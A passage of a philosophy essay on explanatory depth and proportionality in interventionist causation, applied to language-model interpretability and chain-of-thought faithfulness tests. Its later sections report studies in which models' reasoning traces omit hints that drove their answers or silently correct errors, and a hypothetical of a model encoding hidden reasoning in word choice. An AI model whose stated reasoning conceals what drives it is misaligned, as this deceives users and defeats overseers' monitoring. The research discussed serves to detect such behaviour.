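A coarse explanation and a fine one can both be true, as can a black-box account and one that describes the model's internals. If explaining something means answering what-if questions, as interventionism holds, it seems that the more detailed explanation should always be better. Weslake (2010) argues in *Explanatory Depth* that interventionism implies this. He calls this fundamentalism, the view that no other science can explain anything more deeply than fundamental physics in any respect.

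In an example from Woodward, a gas is in a cylinder with a movable piston. Someone pulls the piston back while a heater keeps the temperature constant, and the gas expands and settles at a new pressure. We could explain the new pressure by following the position and momentum of every molecule, or by using the ideal gas law. Woodward claimed in 2003 that the molecular explanation leaves out the conditions under which the pressure would have been different.

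Weslake replies that nothing is missing. The laws that govern the molecules also apply to every other starting state, so they determine what the pressure would have been at any other volume or temperature. If the physical facts determine all the others, we can in principle use fundamental physics to answer every what-if question that we can answer with the gas law, and many more.

Franklin-Hall reaches a similar conclusion about black boxes. A full account of a car's engine covers every question the pedal account does, and also what would happen if pressing the pedal stopped working. She regards this as a problem for interventionism, because the theory then cannot make sense of a widespread preference for some high-level explanations, and she argues that proportionality does not help.

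Weslake responds by adding another measure of depth, which he calls abstraction. An explanation is more abstract if it applies to a wider range of possible systems. The gas-law explanation applies to many more kinds of system than a complete description of the molecules, which fits only one. It would hold even if the molecules obeyed Newton's laws instead of quantum mechanics. Woodward doubts that impossible cases like this are relevant. The gas law might also hold in a world where little men moved the molecules around, but that doesn't make it a better explanation of real gases.

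Woodward's main reply is that an explanation has to show the dependence it relies on, by giving us information from which we can tell how the outcome would change. Even if the behaviour of the stock market follows in principle from particle physics, pointing this out doesn't explain why prices fell. Woodward compares such a claim to saying that a proof exists without producing it. In the 1950s, the physicist Richard Feynman said he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory that governs the electrons involved. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later explained it by showing what it depended on.

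He thinks a high-level explanation can be just as good as a low-level one if the extra details in the low-level one are conditionally irrelevant, but he does not claim it would be better if we had both. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, goes further, arguing that interventionism favours moderately abstract explanations because they balance specificity and generality.

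### A complete list of weights and activations

Neural networks are a useful test of this dispute because we can get a complete low-level description of them. GPT-OSS-20B has roughly 20 billion weights, and anyone can download them. A researcher can run the model on 204 + 443 and record every activation to get a full account of how it arrived at 647.

A researcher can't answer any what-if questions from the activations alone, because they describe a single run. But with the weights and the program that uses them, the researcher can change the prompt, the trace or any activation and run the model again. Weslake's point therefore applies to a network in practice and not just in principle. A computer can quickly derive 647 from the model's weights, whereas nobody can derive a stock market crash from particle physics. Woodward allows that we might exhibit a derivation that is too long for people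 to follow, so a printout of every calculation might seem to meet his requirement.

But the printout would show only that these particular numbers lead to 647. To learn that the answer depends on the tens digit of 443 and not on, say, the spacing of the prompt, someone has to compare runs and work out what they have in common. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and each run gives the answer for only one pair. The dependence appears in the general statement drawn from the comparison, which is much shorter and coarser than a list of the runs. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* says that computer scientists have created systems they do not understand. The developers of those systems have always had the weights. This supports Woodward's view that having the resources to answer what-if questions is not the same as having an explanation.

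The list also does badly on Weslake's measure of abstraction because it describes only one model. The account of addition in terms of rough sizes and last digits applies more widely, since Anthropic's researchers found the same structure in both a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Even if more detail always made an explanation better, that would be no reason to prefer the circuit to the trace. The best explanation of the run on 204 + 443 would then be a complete record of it, including both the written tokens and the activations, and the trace and the circuit would each be a small part of that record.

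Woodward's requirement rules out the bare list, but it doesn't settle how much to simplify. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could faithfully describe Claude's mechanisms. To make their graphs readable, they removed the weaker connections and grouped similar features. The simplified graphs make it easier to see what an answer depends on, but they can leave out some of those dependencies.

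## Proportionality: how much detail a cause should include

A trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at targets of any shade of red and to ignore other colours. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could explain this by saying that the target was scarlet or that it was red. The philosopher Stephen Yablo, who introduced the example in 1992, thought that "red" gave the better explanation, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target. In his view, a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include enough detail to account for the effect and no more.

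Explanations of language models involve similar choices, such as whether to cite the exact numbers an attention head computed or just the digit they encode. Proportionality might be a reason to leave out detail even if readers could cope with all of it.

### Woodward's condition P

In 2010, Woodward adapted Yablo's idea to interventionism. An interventionist explanation has to indicate what would have happened otherwise, so each description of the cause has to become a variable with at least two values. "The target was red" becomes a variable with the values red and not red, and the effect is a variable with the values peck and not peck. Woodward's condition, which he labelled P, begins by requiring that the effect depend systematically on the cause under interventions. It then sets out an ideal with two clauses:

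- (a) The account of this dependence gives accurate information about when each alternative state of the effect would occur.
- (b) It gives only that information, so it doesn't separate states of the cause that make no difference to the effect.

The variable with the values red and not red meets both clauses. A variable with the values scarlet and not scarlet fails clause (a), because it implies that the pigeon would ignore a crimson target. A list of every shade, with a rule for which ones the pigeon pecks at, meets clause (a) because, as Blanchard points out, everything it implies is true. But it fails clause (b), because it separates scarlet from crimson.

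Some philosophers, including Christian List and Peter Menzies, hold that a causal claim has to be proportional to be true. Woodward disagrees. His minimal condition for causation requires only that some change to the cause would change the effect. Changing the colour from scarlet to blue would have stopped the pigeon pecking, so by this condition it is true that the scarlet colour caused the pecking.

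He also considers a stricter condition, under which every intervention that changes the cause from one of two values to the other must change the effect. Under that condition, the claim about scarlet is false if the other value is "not scarlet", because painting the target crimson would make it not scarlet. Woodward doesn't think either condition is uniquely correct. He argues that we would need something like proportionality in any case, because a claim can meet even the stricter condition and still be uninformative about most values of the cause. In the chapter on proportionality in *Causation with a Human Face*, Woodward (2021) treats it as a matter of degree, whereas a claim is either true or false.

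An explanation of 647 that cites too much detail about a head's activations may still be true, and confirming it by experiment does not show that the level of detail was right.

### Two counterexamples and a revised condition

Franklin-Hall found that a variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan, also satisfies P. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so the values of the cause match the values of the effect one to one, and everything the variable implies is accurate. On a literal reading of P, an explanation that uses this variable is as good as one that uses red, although it gives no information about crimson, green or any other colour.

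The same method works for any event. If we pair the state the cause was actually in, described as finely as we like, with any other finely described state that would have changed the effect, the result will always satisfy P. P therefore can't favour the coarser description.

Patching experiments often use variables of this kind. A researcher who compares 204 + 443 with 204 + 453 has varied one tens digit between 4 and 5. The result may be enough to explain why the model answered 647 rather than 657. To explain how the tens digit of the model's answer depends on the tens digit in the question, the researcher would also have to test the other eight digits.

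While Franklin-Hall's example suggests that P is too weak, another example suggests that clause (b) is too strong. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagined in 2012 that one quantity, Y, depends on another, X, through a function that gives the same result for two different inputs:

f(3) = f(22) = 6

Suppose that X was 3, so Y was 6. Changing X to 22 would have left Y at 6, though other values of X give other values of Y. Clause (b) therefore counts against citing the exact value of X and in favour of citing "X was 3 or 22". Shapiro and Sober used this example against the view that causes must be proportional, and it does seem absurd to deny that X being 3 caused Y to be 6. Woodward accepts the example and goes further, as he sees no reason to think an explanation is worse merely because its function isn't one-to-one.

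Addition has the same structure. For example, 448 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers add up to 647, and swapping one pair for another would leave a correct answer unchanged. The equation Y = X₁ + X₂ would therefore be a defective account of how a model adds under clause (b), even if it was right about every sum.

In 2018, Woodward replaced P with a condition he calls P*. It applies when we compare explanations of the same effect that use different variables and all meet his minimal condition. Other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that more fully represents what the effect depends on. A good explanation should also not imply dependence where there is none.

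P* handles both examples. Red does better than scarlet-or-cyan because it covers all the colours that the other variable omits. Shapiro and Sober's function represents everything that Y depends on, so there is nothing wrong with it.

However, the long list of shades now does just as well as red, because the list and its rule together give exactly the same information about when the pigeon will peck. Woodward would at most object that the list is less economical. Blanchard is not entirely convinced that Shapiro and Sober's example justifies giving up the preference for red. In the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* (2024), Rubenstein writes that Woodward abandoned the attempt to show that high-level explanations are better than low-level ones when he dropped clause (b).

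### When the finer variable is more useful

There may even be reasons to prefer the finer variable. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, describes hanging a picture that weighs 32 pounds on a hook that can hold 20. The picture falls. On Yablo's view, we should say that it fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds, since the exact weight didn't matter. But the explanation can also take this form:

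W = 32

Fall = g(W)

Therefore Fall = 1

Here W is the weight in pounds, and g(W) is 1 for weights above 20 and 0 otherwise. The first line gives the picture's weight, and the second shows how falling depends on weight. Together they give a complete explanation without suggesting that a 31-pound picture would have stayed up. Hitchcock thinks the demand for proportional causes rests on a hidden assumption that a single phrase after "because" has to convey the information in both lines.

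He prefers the exact weight because it also helps determine what the picture would cost to ship, whether he can lift it and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it. A variable for "more than 20 pounds" explains only one thing.

Woodward agrees and suggests applying proportionality to groups of variables instead of single pairs of cause and effect. If someone can lift up to 50 pounds, one coarse variable can't explain both the falling and the lifting. Temperature, pressure and volume are unusual in that the same level of detail is enough to explain all of them.

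A network's activations may resemble the picture more than the gas. The same activations can affect the next word, the language of the reply and the model's confidence, so a coarse description that is enough to explain one of these effects may omit details that matter to another.

### Why separate causes should stay separate

Franklin-Hall anticipated the reply that her scarlet-or-cyan variable leaves too much out. She considered adding a requirement, exhaustivity, that the values of the cause cover all the circumstances that could bring about the effect or its absence. Red then does better than scarlet-or-cyan, but an even broader variable does better than red. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. We can define a variable with the value 1 if any of these happened or the target was red, and 0 otherwise.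 This variable satisfies P and covers more possibilities than red.

The problem is general, because almost any effect could come about in several ways. In another of Franklin-Hall's examples, a rise in the number of foxes reduces a population of rabbits. Under the requirement, ecologists would have to cite a single factor that combines the rise in foxes with other possible causes, such as floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes that collapse warrens. Scientists don't do this, and Franklin-Hall thinks part of the reason is that such explanations give too little information about what actually happened.

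She considers whether invariance could favour red over the combined variable. Pecking at red requires enough light and a working path from the eye to the brain, and feeding and tickling have other requirements. The combined variable needs all these conditions to hold, so its link to pecking is easier to disrupt than the link from red. But we could build the conditions into the variable, as in "a red target in good light, or food with enough air for the pigeon to smell it", and so on. No change in circumstances would then disrupt the link, but the variable would be even stranger.

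Woodward replies that colour and tickling are separate variables, and that the combined variable wrongly represents them as values of one variable. Scarlet and crimson are values of one variable because a target can't be both all over, but a target can be red while someone tickles the pigeon. A blindfold would break the link between colour and pecking but not the link between tickling and pecking. We can work this out from an account with a separate variable for each cause, but not from one with the combined variable. The combined variable therefore leaves out some of what pecking depends on, and is worse by the standard of P*.

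Scientists already work this way. A statistical model of pecking, for example, would normally have separate terms for colour and tickling. But Woodward needs a way to tell when two causes work by distinct paths, and Rubenstein's survey argues that he hasn't given precise criteria for this.

Blanchard has a different reply, about explanations of single events. He uses a shorter version of the combined variable, "red or tickled or fed". An explanation in terms of red contains everything in the scarlet-or-cyan explanation, because changing the target to cyan is one way of making it not red. But the combined explanation doesn't contain everything in the red one. We can infer from the combined one that the pigeon would not have pecked if someone had prevented all three causes, but not that changing the colour alone would have been enough, since for all we know somebody was tickling the pigeon.

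He concludes that covering more possibilities improves an explanation only when the added possibilities are alternatives to those it already covers, as crimson is to scarlet. By this standard, red is a better explanation than scarlet-or-cyan, but neither red nor the combined variable is better than the other.

Blanchard adds a principle he calls Specificity to show that "red" is the better explanation. An interventionist explanation should identify changes that would have altered the outcome. Unlike "red", "red or tickled or fed" suggests that preventing a tickle might have stopped the pecking, but nobody was tickling the pigeon, so this would have changed nothing.

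His other example is a window that breaks when Suzy throws a rock at it at 3.8 metres per second, though any speed above 3 would have broken it. "Faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than the exact speed because it covers more of the alternatives. It is also better than "a rock faster than 3 metres per second or a bomb", because there was no bomb to prevent. If Blanchard is right, interventionism therefore implies that a moderate amount of detail is best.

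Blanchard's principle doesn't apply to general questions. If someone asks why pigeons peck, he thinks it is fine to list everything that makes them peck. Even for single events, a critic might say that "a red target" is itself a combination, since the target could have been a red tile or a red shirt. Blanchard replies that the phrase refers to the particular object the pigeon saw. Rubenstein is doubtful, and warns in a survey that the principle may count many ordinary causes as improper combinations unless Blanchard adds a metaphysical assumption about which groupings are genuine.

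The survey also considers appealing directly to such an assumption, by requiring causes to be natural properties, ones that mark real divisions in the world. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red and yellow objects, and physicists discover that all such objects reflect a special kind of photon that pigeons can't distinguish from others. "Red or yellow" would then be more natural than we thought, but no better as an explanation of the pecking.

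Whichever reply is best, an explanation of the model's answer, 647, should keep the question and the reasoning trace as separate variables. Saying only that either the question or the trace called for this answer might be true, but it would hide what happens when a researcher changes "644" to "654" in the trace and leaves the question alone.

### When further detail makes no difference

P* permits us to use red instead of the long list of shades, because the list adds nothing about when the pigeon will peck. Woodward explains such cases through conditional irrelevance. Let E be the effect, C a coarse variable and D a more detailed one. D is irrelevant to E conditional on C if three things are true:

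1. Some interventions on C change E.
2. Some interventions on D change E.
3. Once an intervention has fixed C, no further change to D that is compatible with that value of C changes E.

For any value c and any details d and d′ that are compatible with it, the last requirement is:

E(do(C = c), do(D = d)) = E(do(C = c), do(D = d′))

The exact shade of the target is irrelevant to pecking in this sense, given whether the target is red.

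It is not always obvious whether a coarse variable passes this test. Suppose a model adds correctly, the first number is 204, and we want to explain the tens digit of the answer. The tens digit of the second number is not enough, because the units may carry. Adding 443 gives 647, but adding 448 gives 652, although both have a 4 in the tens place. A variable that records both the tens digit of the second number and whether the units carry does pass. If that digit is 4 and the units don't carry, the tens digit of the answer is 4, whether the second number is 443, 142 or 745.

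Conditional irrelevance requires more than multiple realisability, the idea that different detailed states can amount to the same coarse state. Here 443 and 448 both realise "4 in the tens place", but they have different effects. We can safely ignore the details only if every way of realising the coarse state leads to the same result.

Exact conditional irrelevance may be rare, but approximate conditional irrelevance is common. Once we fix the temperature and volume of a gas, the positions and speeds of its molecules make no difference to the pressure except in extremely unlikely arrangements. Woodward also cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observed that if such details mattered, we would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. They discussed a simple computer model that reproduces realistic fluid flow while ignoring most of what the fluid's particles do.

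Woodward stresses that this is a fact about the world. Our limitations give us a reason to want simple explanations, but they don't guarantee that any exist. In some systems, the details might matter in ways that no small set of coarse variables can capture, and we might then be unable to explain their behaviour at all.

Which details are irrelevant also depends on what we are trying to explain. Temperature and volume are enough to explain the pressure of a gas, but physicists need quantum mechanics to explain its specific heat, which is how much energy it takes to warm the gas. In neuroscience, the Hodgkin–Huxley model explains when a neuron fires in terms of the voltage across its membrane, but not how the molecules in the membrane open and close to let charged particles through. Woodward expects some facts about the brain to affect behaviour even when we hold a person's psychological states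 fixed. If so, the best explanation would include both neural and psychological variables.

Proportionality often permits a coarse variable without requiring it. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo illustrate this with a lightbulb. Suppose a two-position switch controls the bulb completely, and so does a ten-position dial, with five positions for on and five for off. The dial is as proportional to the light as the switch is, even though two settings would be enough.

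### Measuring proportionality in bits

Information theory offers a way to put numbers on these comparisons. The basic quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain the value of a variable is. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is:

H(X) = −∑ₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The information that a cause C provides about an effect E is the amount by which setting C reduces the uncertainty about E:

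I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C)

Here H(E | C) is the average uncertainty that remains about E once we know which value an intervention gave to C.

In an invented example, a model answers multiple-choice questions, and each prompt includes an answer suggested by someone. The model always adopts suggestions from four kinds of expert, such as professors, and never adopts suggestions from four kinds of layperson. A researcher sets the source to each of the eight kinds equally often, so the model adopts half of the suggestions and the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit.

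We could describe the cause with the full source variable, which has eight equally likely values and therefore an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Knowing the source removes all uncertainty about what the model will do, so it provides 1 bit of information about the outcome. We could also describe the cause only as "expert or not", which has two equally likely values and an entropy of 1 bit. This description also settles the outcome, so it provides the same 1 bit of information.

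For "professor or not", the calculation takes more steps. The source is a professor one time in eight, so the entropy of this variable is:

(1/8) log₂ 8 + (7/8) log₂ (8/7) ≈ 0.54

When the source is a professor, the model always adopts the suggestion. Otherwise, three of the seven remaining kinds of source are experts, so the model adopts it with probability 3/7, which leaves 0.985 bits of uncertainty. The source is not a professor seven times in eight, so the average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 0.985 ≈ 0.86 bits. The variable therefore provides about 1 − 0.86 = 0.14 bits.

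*Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation* (Gebharter and Eronen, 2023) discusses dividing this information by the entropy of the effect, the entropy of the cause, or their joint entropy, which is the entropy of the cause plus the uncertainty that remains about the effect once the cause is known. The results for the example are as follows.

| Variable | Its entropy | Information about the outcome | Divided by its own entropy | Divided by joint entropy | Divided by entropy of outcome |
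|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Expert or not | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Professor or not | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Dividing by the variable's own entropy lowers the score when the variable draws distinctions that make no difference, so "expert or not" scores higher than the full list. Gebharter and Eronen call this ratio the specificity of the effect. They divide by the joint entropy to measure proportionality, because the result is lower both when the cause leaves the effect uncertain and when it draws needless distinctions, which correspond to clauses (a) and (b) of P. Dividing by the entropy of the outcome gives what they call the specificity of the cause. Needless distinctions don't lower this ratio, so the full list and "expert or not" tie, as they do under P*.

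"Professor or not" does badly on all three measures because it leaves out three other sources that have the same effect. "Professor" is the most exact description of the model's input on some occasions, but the full list is just as exact and includes the other three sources.

These rankings depend on which interventions the researcher counts. Suppose the researcher never tests the other three kinds of expert, and uses a professor half the time and the four kinds of layperson equally for the other half. "Professor or not" and "expert or not" then always go together. Each has an entropy of 1 bit and provides 1 bit of information, so both score 1 on every measure. The list of sources has five possible values and an entropy of 2 bits, so it scores 0.5 when we divide by its own entropy. "Professor or not" has moved from last place to a tie for first, although the model has not changed. Leaving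 out the other colours raises the score of Franklin-Hall's scarlet-or-cyan variable in the same way.

Gebharter and Eronen weight interventions by how often each value occurs before anyone intervenes, and they note that other weightings are possible. For a language model, their choice would make the ranking depend on which prompts people send. Equal weights avoid this, but they make the ranking depend on how the researcher divides up the sources. A list with forty kinds of expert and four of layperson would produce different numbers from a list divided another way.

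### What the measures imply about high-level causes

Gebharter and Eronen use the measures to ask whether a mental state or the brain state that realises it is the better cause of a later mental state. They construct examples in which the mental state is more proportional and others in which the brain state is. Philosophers therefore need evidence about the particular system to decide which is the better cause.

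If it makes no difference how the brain realises the mental state, the mental state is at least as proportional as the brain state. But Gebharter and Eronen doubt that this condition is often met. One way of realising a mental state might lead to the next mental state with a probability of 0.7 and another with a probability of 0.69, and that difference would be enough to break the condition.

Gebharter and Eronen also argue that proportionality is the wrong measure for comparing explanations. If a good explanation answers what-if questions about an effect, we should ask how much information the cause provides about that effect. A coarse variable can provide at most as much as a detailed one, because anyone who knows the exact brain state also knows the mental state it realises, just as anyone who knows the exact source of a suggestion knows whether it came from an expert. Woodward reaches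 the same conclusion, but they think he does so by giving up on proportionality, since needless detail no longer counts against a cause under P*.

A small change to the invented example makes the measures rank the variables differently. Suppose the model still always adopts a professor's suggestion but adopts those of other experts only 90% of the time. With all eight sources equally common again, the full list provides about 0.82 bits of information about what the model will do and "expert or not" about 0.80, so the list is now slightly more informative. When we divide by joint entropy, however, "expert or not" scores 0.67 and the list only 0.26, which makes the coarse variable much more proportional.

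Kinney and Lombrozo think that people often accept such losses deliberately. For example, we say that smoking causes lung cancer, not that smoking a certain number of high-tar cigarettes over twenty years causes it. Even if one brand were slightly more dangerous than the rest, someone who wanted to avoid cancer might reasonably consider only whether to smoke. By Woodward's standard, however, a variable that included the brand would be better, because it would represent more of what the disease depends on.

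Kinney and Lombrozo point to an alternative from Kinney's earlier work, which is to measure how much a person would pay to learn the value of each variable before acting. They should pay no more for the finer variable if it would never change what they do. The extra 0.02 bits are of no use to an engineer who plans to remove every expert's suggestion from a model's prompts, but they are useful to a researcher who wants to know why the model trusts professors more than other experts.

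Woodward doesn't want the right level of detail to depend on individual interests in this way, though he accepts that our interests influence which effects we choose to explain. He wrote that coarse variables can sometimes absorb fine ones without significant loss, and by this he meant cases like the gas, where the loss is practically zero. Kinney and Lombrozo doubt that there is an objective limit on how much information an explanation may lose, because even the claim that smoking causes lung cancer is valuable mainly to people who want to prevent the disease.

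## Testing whether a reasoning trace explains the answer

Researchers test whether a model's written steps influenced its answer and whether those steps accurately describe how the model reached it. Researchers tend to call both properties faithfulness, so a trace can pass one faithfulness test and fail another. To interpret the results, we need to know what the researcher changed and which what-if question that change answers.

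### What each test changes

One common test adds a hint to the prompt. Suppose a model answers 647 to 204 + 443, and a researcher asks again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is 657. If the model switches to 657, the hint was a cause of the new answer, since the model answered 647 without it. The researcher then checks whether the trace mentions the professor. This test changes only the prompt, not the trace.

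*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasoning for the choice that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

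Other tests change the trace and leave the prompt alone. Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut traces short and asked for the answer immediately, inserted mistakes, and replaced whole traces with filler such as a row of dots. Cutting a trace tests whether the model needs it, while inserting a mistake tests whether a wrong trace constrains what the model writes next. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes these two properties. For example, a model might not need its trace to answer 647, because it can add the numbers directly, but still follow the trace and answer 657 when a researcher changes "644" to "654".

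A researcher can also swap in a whole trace from another problem. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes a method that pairs a problem with reasoning generated for a modified version of it. Here, that would mean asking for 204 + 443 but supplying the steps for 204 + 453. Agreement between trace and answer shows very little unless the researcher makes some change like this, so *Breaking the Chain* (2026) measures agreement before and after an edit to the model's intermediate results. If the model's answer matches its own results but doesn't change to match the edited ones, the model probably got the answer directly from the question.

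Martin Tutek and colleagues (2025) change the model's weights instead. They train the model until it is much less likely to produce one step of its own trace, then ask the question again without letting it write a trace. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful. Suppose the question is whether a metal spoon will get hot in soup, and one step is that metals conduct heat. Deleting that sentence from the trace leaves the knowledge in the weights, where the model can still use it, so this method, called unlearning, tries to remove the knowledge itself.

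Causal mediation analysis changes the prompt and the trace separately, to find out how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace.

| Test | What the researcher changes | What-if question |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | The prompt | Would the answer have been different without the hint, and did the model report this? |
| Edited step | One step of the trace | Would the answer have followed a different step? |
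| Filler | The whole trace | Would the answer have been the same without the trace's content? |
| Unlearning | The weights | Would the answer have been different if the model had lacked what the step states? |
| Mediation | The prompt and the trace, separately | How much of the hint's effect passes through the trace? |

### When a model ignores a planted mistake

Lanham and colleagues found that the answers of larger models depended less on their traces. They suggested that this is because larger models can often predict the answer confidently before writing anything, and they reported evidence for this. How often removing the entire trace changed a model's answer was a good guide to how the model would respond to the other edits.

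A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, compares inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning to a psychology experiment. Someone asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris. A machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets you finish the sentence. If you say "French", you contradict what you just said, and the experimenter records you as unfaithful. To count as faithful, you would have to answer "Italian", which you know is false.

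The post also argues that the answer's dependence on the trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for the trace to be accurate. It isn't necessary because a model may work out an easy answer internally, then write out both the steps and the answer. The steps could accurately describe the internal work even though changing them wouldn't change the answer. Dependence isn't sufficient because the answer might depend on the text in a way a reader can't see. For example, the model could write an argument from B while using its choice of words to encode a hidden argument from C.

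The first half of this argument fits the interventionist account well. A reader could still learn what caused the answer from a trace that had no effect on it, just as an accurate barometer indicates a storm without causing it. Editing the text tests only whether the trace helped cause the answer.

### The case against relying on traces

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (lead author Fazl Barez) argues that traces are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". This claim is about what people can safely conclude from reading a trace, whereas the forum post was about what an editing test can establish.

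The paper sets three requirements for a faithful trace: the reasoning must be sound by the standards of the subject, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, and the trace must disclose the relevant causes. The paper doesn't interpret the last requirement strictly, and accepts that a trace can be useful without matching the internal computation one to one. The first requirement is odd if faithfulness means matching the process that produced the output. A trace that accurately reported a model's bad reasoning would fail this requirement, even though it would correctly explain a wrong answer.

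Most of the evidence is that traces are not sufficient to explain the answer. In hint experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Models also correct mistakes without saying so. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then later uses 13. Following the written steps would give a different answer from the model's, so something outside those steps must have supplied the 13.

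The paper gives less attention to the claim that a trace is not necessary for explaining an answer. The claim is easy to accept, because Lindsey and colleagues explained how Claude added 36 and 59 even though it had written no steps.

Barez and his co-authors worry that many researchers take traces at face value. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought treat it as a way of interpreting the model. They recommend checking a trace by changing its steps or the model's activations, but acknowledge that a trace that passes may still leave out other important steps, because passing shows only that the steps it includes influenced the answer.

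### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to concluding from hint tests that a trace is unfaithful. They argue that any short account of a model's computation must leave things out, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

They first repeated the hint test on three small models, two from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family, using multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in a block of metadata, or black squares that marked the right option in the examples and the suggested option in the question. It always pointed to an option the model had not chosen when there was no hint. When the model switched to the suggested option, the test flagged at least 80% of traces as unfaithful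 for every model, dataset and type of hint. For the metadata and the black squares, it flagged nearly all.

A language model labelled each trace as mentioning the hint or not. Its labels matched the researchers' 80% of the time, so any single label could easily be wrong.

Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other tests to the flagged traces. In the filler test, they replaced the trace with three dots. This changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for the smaller Llama model with the black squares. The second test, unlearning, removes a step of the trace from the model's weights, and it gave higher rates for the Llama models. For every task and hint, at least half of the smaller model's eligible traces contained a step whose removal changed the answer. The Gemma model did better on the filler test and worse on unlearning.

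These two results don't support the same conclusion. The unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace, so the traces that pass are ones the model didn't need. Passing may show that the model uses the knowledge stated in a step, whether or not it reads the step. The test is also lenient, because a trace passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. The researchers chose their settings so that unlearning a step would leave at least 95% of answers to other questions unchanged. If unlearning each step had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a trace with five steps would pass by accident about 23% of the time. That could account for a good part of a 50% pass rate, but not all of it.

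The disagreement between tests also matters for training models to write better traces. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), training that improves a model's score on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its score on others.

### Mentioning the hint at least once

If models leave out hints because they have to be selective, they might mention them when they have more chances to explain themselves. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each question and estimated how likely it was that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. If n responses switched to the suggested answer and m of those mentioned the hint, the estimate for that question is:

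faithful@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The Gemma model's average for the professor's opinion reached nearly 0.9 with 16 traces, while the Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra traces made little difference for the metadata and the black squares. The researchers think models may treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging.

The figure of 0.9 is easy to misread, because it can be high even when few traces mention the professor. Suppose 100 responses to a question switched and only 10 of their traces mentioned the professor. The chance that a sample of 16 of these traces includes at least one mention is then 0.84. Unreliable labels could also raise the figure, since it takes only one trace in the 16 wrongly labelled as mentioning the professor.

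The result shows that the Gemma model's traces sometimes include the professor's influence. But we usually want to explain a single answer, and we have only one trace for it. If that trace leaves out the professor, a mention in another run doesn't make it complete. For the other two hints, the flat results don't support the idea that the traces are merely incomplete.

### Direct and indirect effects

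A hint can affect the answer by two routes. The model can read the hint when it produces the answer, or the hint can change the trace, which then changes the answer. Mediation analysis separates these. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the suggested answer when the prompt is x and the trace is c. Let xₕ be the prompt with the hint and cₕ the trace that the model writes after reading it. Averaged over many questions, the effects are:

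Total effect = p(xₕ, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, the researcher adds the hint to the prompt but makes the model use the trace it wrote without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher removes the hint but keeps the trace the model wrote with it. Medical statisticians can't observe mixed cases like these in a patient, so they have to make assumptions about them. A researcher studying a model can create them by pasting the trace from one run under the prompt from another.

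In an invented example, the four combinations give these probabilities of the suggested answer:

| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The total effect is 0.85, the direct effect 0.30 and the indirect effect 0.40. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.70 because the hint and the trace reinforce each other when both are present. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) sets out the standard framework, in which we measure the indirect effect with the hint in place. The indirect effect is then 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and the two effects add up to 0.85. So the trace accounts for either 47% or 65% of the total effect, depending on the definition. Zaman and Srivastava use the first definition, which gives 47%.

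For every model and task, traces that never mentioned the professor still carried part of the professor's influence. The direct effect was significantly larger for the Gemma model on two of the three tasks, and the indirect effect was larger for the bigger Llama model on two. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata, and the indirect effect with the black squares. Some traces worked mainly by making the other options less likely.

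Zaman and Srivastava conclude that these traces are not purely after-the-fact rationalisations. That is right if a rationalisation is text with no influence on the answer. But a model could read the professor's opinion, settle on C, and then write a one-sided argument for C. Pasting that argument under a prompt without the hint would probably make the model lean towards C there too. The indirect effect would be large, even though the model chose its answer before finding reasons for it.

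### When an omission misleads

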